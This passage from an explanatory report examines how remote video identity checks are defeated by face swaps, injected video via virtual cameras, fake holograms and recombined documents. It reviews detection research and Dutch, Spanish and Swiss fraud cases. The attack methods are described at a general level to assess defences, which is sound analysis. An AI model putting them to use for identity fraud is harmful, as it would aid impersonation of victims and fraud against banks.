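Both methods usually involve the channel as well, because the altered video has to reach the provider instead of the camera's picture. Specialists call this an injection attack. In a presentation attack, such as holding up a printed forgery or wearing a mask, the camera and the channel work normally.

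*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that protects only the face. The detector uses face recognition to turn the face in each video frame into a list of numbers. It measures how much these numbers change from frame to frame and how far they are from those for the photo on the person's identity document. A face swap tends to cause small fluctuations that a real face does not. When tested on a different collection of videos from the one it was trained on, the detector beat an earlier method by 21.5 percentage points.

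The detector relies on the photo on the document being genuine. In the recombination attack, that photo was false, while the live face was real and matched it, so the detector would not have caught the attack. A stricter document check would not solve the whole problem either, because it cannot catch a face swap if the fraudster is holding the victim's real card.

In 2022 Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that nine of the ten identity-check services it had tested were vulnerable to face swaps. Together with the CCC's results from the same year, this suggests that weak defences were common in checks of faces as well as documents. However, Sensity had a commercial interest in the finding, and it is weak evidence about the products on sale in 2026.

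### Checking holograms with software

In *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (2026), Pouliquen, Chazalon and colleagues tried to build software that examines holograms more closely than the providers did in Tschirsich's tests. Three of the five researchers work for the Video-Ident provider IDnow, and the team also includes members of the French engineering school EPITA. They published their code and data, so others can check the results.

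The researchers added 1,200 videos of forgeries to an existing public collection of specimen documents. In 750 of them, the forger holds up plain prints and imitates a hologram by using lighting or switching between prints. In the other 450, the prints carry holographic material, so the colours shift when the card tilts, but it is not the genuine hologram.

Their program lines up the frames of a video and calculates the median colour of each pixel over the clip. This gives a picture of everything that stays the same, including the printed photo. The program subtracts that picture from every frame, which leaves mainly the changing light of the hologram. A classifier then checks each frame, and the program accepts the document if enough frames pass.

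The researchers compared this method with an earlier hologram detector and with a general classifier that can use any sign of forgery, such as traces of printing. The table shows the share of attacks each method detected.

| Method | Replaced photo | Plain prints | Switching between prints | Moving holographic effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hologram detector | 92% | 81% | 14% | 2% |
| General classifier | 70% | 82% | 90% | 52% |
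| New method | 59% | 93% | 28% | 61% |

The earlier detector responds to any hologram, so a forger who uses the wrong one almost always gets past it. It did best on replaced photos, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They think the new method struggles with these because parts of the genuine hologram remain visible around the false photo. The results also varied a lot between test runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for the 59 per cent figure.

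A provider could combine the methods, since they miss different attacks. But each extra test may also reject some genuine documents, and the researchers had no new genuine samples to measure this with.

The study does not show how the software would have handled the CCC's attack. The researchers left out deepfakes on the grounds that these require an injected video or a recording of a screen, which other research covers. A recombined picture is harder to detect than a photo stuck onto a card because its holograms are real. Software that checks only whether a hologram moves correctly could well accept it.

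### Testing the live face

Face-swap software tends to make mistakes when someone turns their head far or puts a hand in front of their face. Firc and colleagues, most of them at Brno University of Technology, tested whether providers can detect face swaps by asking for random gestures. Six volunteers completed 108 live sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with a face swapped in by one of two publicly available programs. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed a random series of actions, usually six, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye.

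Meanwhile, a detector scored the video for signs of manipulation. It had not been trained on either of the two programs, which made the test more realistic because a provider cannot know in advance which software a fraudster will use.

The researchers measured the detector's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The detector reached 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the gestures.

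Turning the head looked promising as a way to detect both programs, while facial expressions made no clear difference, but six people are too few for a reliable ranking of the gestures. Covering part of the face made one of the programs harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. This is probably because the researchers had switched on a feature of that program that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered, but they did not repeat the test with the feature off.

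Tschirsich's software had dealt with a finger on the card in much the same way, so there is now evidence against both the finger test and the hand test in BaFin's rules.

The hand test may still be useful if the provider also measures how long each gesture takes. Volunteers with a swapped face typically took about a second longer to complete a gesture, and the delay best separated attacks from genuine sessions when the volunteers covered their faces. Some of the delay came from the software rather than the person, so a provider would have to work out what is normal for its own system.

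The researchers' complete system combined several signals and required the volunteers to finish every gesture in time. It missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. Suppose a provider with the same error rates handles 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks:

- It misses 2.8 per cent of the 100 attacks, or about 3.
- It rejects 11.1 per cent of the 9,900 honest customers, or about 1,100.

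Only about one in twelve of the people the provider rejects is a fraudster. The provider could send these cases to its employees instead, but they would then have to review 12 per cent of all sessions, three times the share that Nect's employees must review.

The error rates are rough, since one more missed attack would have raised the miss rate by half. All six volunteers came from the same broad ethnic group, and the researchers discarded sessions in which someone ran out of time. The study is stronger evidence that gestures can help than that any given provider would achieve these error rates.

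### Detecting a false camera

A provider can also look for signs that the video doesn't come from a real camera. Fraudsters often use a virtual camera, a program that a phone or computer treats as a camera but that delivers video from other software. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for virtual cameras at Verigram, an identity-check company in Kazakhstan.

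In the test, a website sends the camera a request to change its settings, and a machine-learning model compares the response with those of real and virtual cameras. The test does not use the content of the video. The researchers used data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks.

The provider has to choose how strict the test should be. A setting that misses 10 per cent of virtual cameras wrongly rejects 14.6 per cent of genuine users. Reducing the misses to 1 per cent raises wrong rejections to 68.3 per cent, and reducing them to 0.1 per cent raises wrong rejections to 91.7 per cent. The researchers therefore suggest that providers use a lenient setting and rely on other tests to catch the virtual cameras it misses. They also report noticeably better results after training on more data.

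Such a test does not depend on which part of the picture the fraudster has altered. It could in principle expose a recombination attack that runs through a virtual camera. But it does not detect false video that enters the system in other ways, or a forged card in front of a real camera.

The test also runs on a device the fraudster controls. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could falsify the camera's responses, but think this would probably take more expertise and effort than it is worth. German providers had made the same argument about manipulated video before Tschirsich's attack.

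### Fraud with altered faces

In 2019, the German government knew of no fraud involving manipulated video. By 2026, courts and police elsewhere in Europe were dealing with fraudsters who altered their faces.

In the Netherlands, a man opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The bank's check compared an identity document with a selfie, and he got past it with doctored images of his own face. He had found some of the documents on social media, and others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat.

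Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that a man opened 47 accounts at ABN Amro using deepfake photos of victims. Criminals used the accounts for purposes including helpdesk fraud, in which callers pretend to work for the victim's bank. In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended.

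The case involved selfies rather than a live conversation, so it does not show that a Video-Ident operator would have been fooled. But it weakens the providers' old argument about cost, at least for faces, since this man faked them dozens of times for ordinary bank accounts.

A Spanish case from August 2026 is closer to Video-Ident. Police in Murcia arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to pass video checks, using the details of more than 30 real people. According to the police statement, as summarised in *Deepfake beim Video-Ident* (Wannenmacher, 2026), he held up forged Spanish identity cards with altered photos, placed coloured lamps so that the cards seemed to have holograms, and used software to match his face to the photo during the call.

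SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes an attack on a security company authorised to issue digital certificates, which people use for legally recognised electronic signatures. The company had already noticed several fraudulent applications. Then, during a live check, a man's face-changing software froze for about a second and the company's security staff saw his real face.

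The suspect allegedly manipulated both the document and the face. A forger can put his own photo on a card and match it without a face swap, but a provider might then notice the same face under 30 names. This is one possible reason for also swapping the face. The recombination attack carries the same risk for a criminal, because it leaves the attacker's real face in the provider's recordings.

The police did not say in their statement whether any of the 38 attempts succeeded. The man is a suspect and no court has convicted him. The case was discovered partly because his software failed, so it provides little evidence of how often a smoother face swap passes an identity check.

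### Switzerland's order for deepfake detection

Switzerland found a similar weakness before its new electronic identity, the E-ID, launched. The federal police office, Fedpol, said security tests showed that fake selfie videos could get into the online check for E-ID applicants. Netzwoche's *Bund beauftragt Elca mit Deepfake-Erkennung für die E-ID* (2026) reported in November that the government had ordered an additional detection module for 4.44 million Swiss francs.

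The supplier is Elca, the IT company that already provides the system for checking applicants. It won that contract in December 2024 after a public tender that did not include deepfake detection. The government awarded the new order without a tender because Fedpol expected technical difficulties and extra costs if another company's product had to work with Elca's system. The main contract runs from January 2027 to March 2036.

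In June 2026 the government postponed the E-ID's launch, planned for that year, partly because it wanted more reliable deepfake detection. It has not set a new date. A fraudulently obtained E-ID carries the same risk as a fraudulently obtained EU wallet, so delaying the launch was probably easier than repairing the damage afterwards.

Elca's module is meant to detect AI-generated or manipulated selfie videos, so the Swiss would need a separate defence against a recombined document. In November 2026, Finma, the Swiss financial regulator, introduced a rule that requires a liveness check in online identification, but this check also protects only the face.

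### Reading the chip instead

Passports and many identity cards contain a chip, and a provider that can read it doesn't have to judge a picture of the document. The issuing state stores the holder's details and photo on the chip. It also calculates a short code from each set of data, which changes if anyone alters the data, and signs the list of codes with a secret key.

The customer holds the document against a phone, which reads the data and sends it to the provider. The provider recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with the state's public key. A fraudster who controls the phone can change the data but cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version. Combining the name from one document with the photo from another also fails because the signature covers both together.

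A fraudster could still copy all the signed data from a real chip and send it later. Many chips prevent this with a second secret key that nobody can read out. The provider sends the chip a new challenge each time, and a copy without the key cannot produce the correct response.

A provider needs official authorisation to request data from the German eID, and the holder enters a PIN. Once the provider and the chip have each proved that they are genuine, the chip releases the requested details over an encrypted connection, but not the photo.

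With either method, the provider still has to establish that the right person is using the document. If the provider can read the photo from the chip, it can compare this trustworthy photo with the customer's live face. But the live face still arrives through the customer's own camera, so the provider needs defences against face swaps and injected video. The BSI and ANSSI noted that many countries do not legally allow service providers to read the photo.

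The eID avoids deepfakes by relying on the PIN, but anyone who has both the card and the PIN can pose as the holder. A chip also does not stop social fraud, the most common kind of attack in IDnow's records, because the victims use their own documents.

People also forget or lose their PINs. Whoever issues a new one has to check the person's identity again, and if that check relies on video alone, a fraudster can attack it instead of the chip. The CCC exploited a similar weakness in 2019 to obtain cards for the health network.

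Few people use the eID, so companies want an alternative for everyone else. IDnow's proposal to keep video as a fallback might get more honest customers to use the eID, but it would do little to stop a fraudster, who could fail the eID step and go on to the video check.
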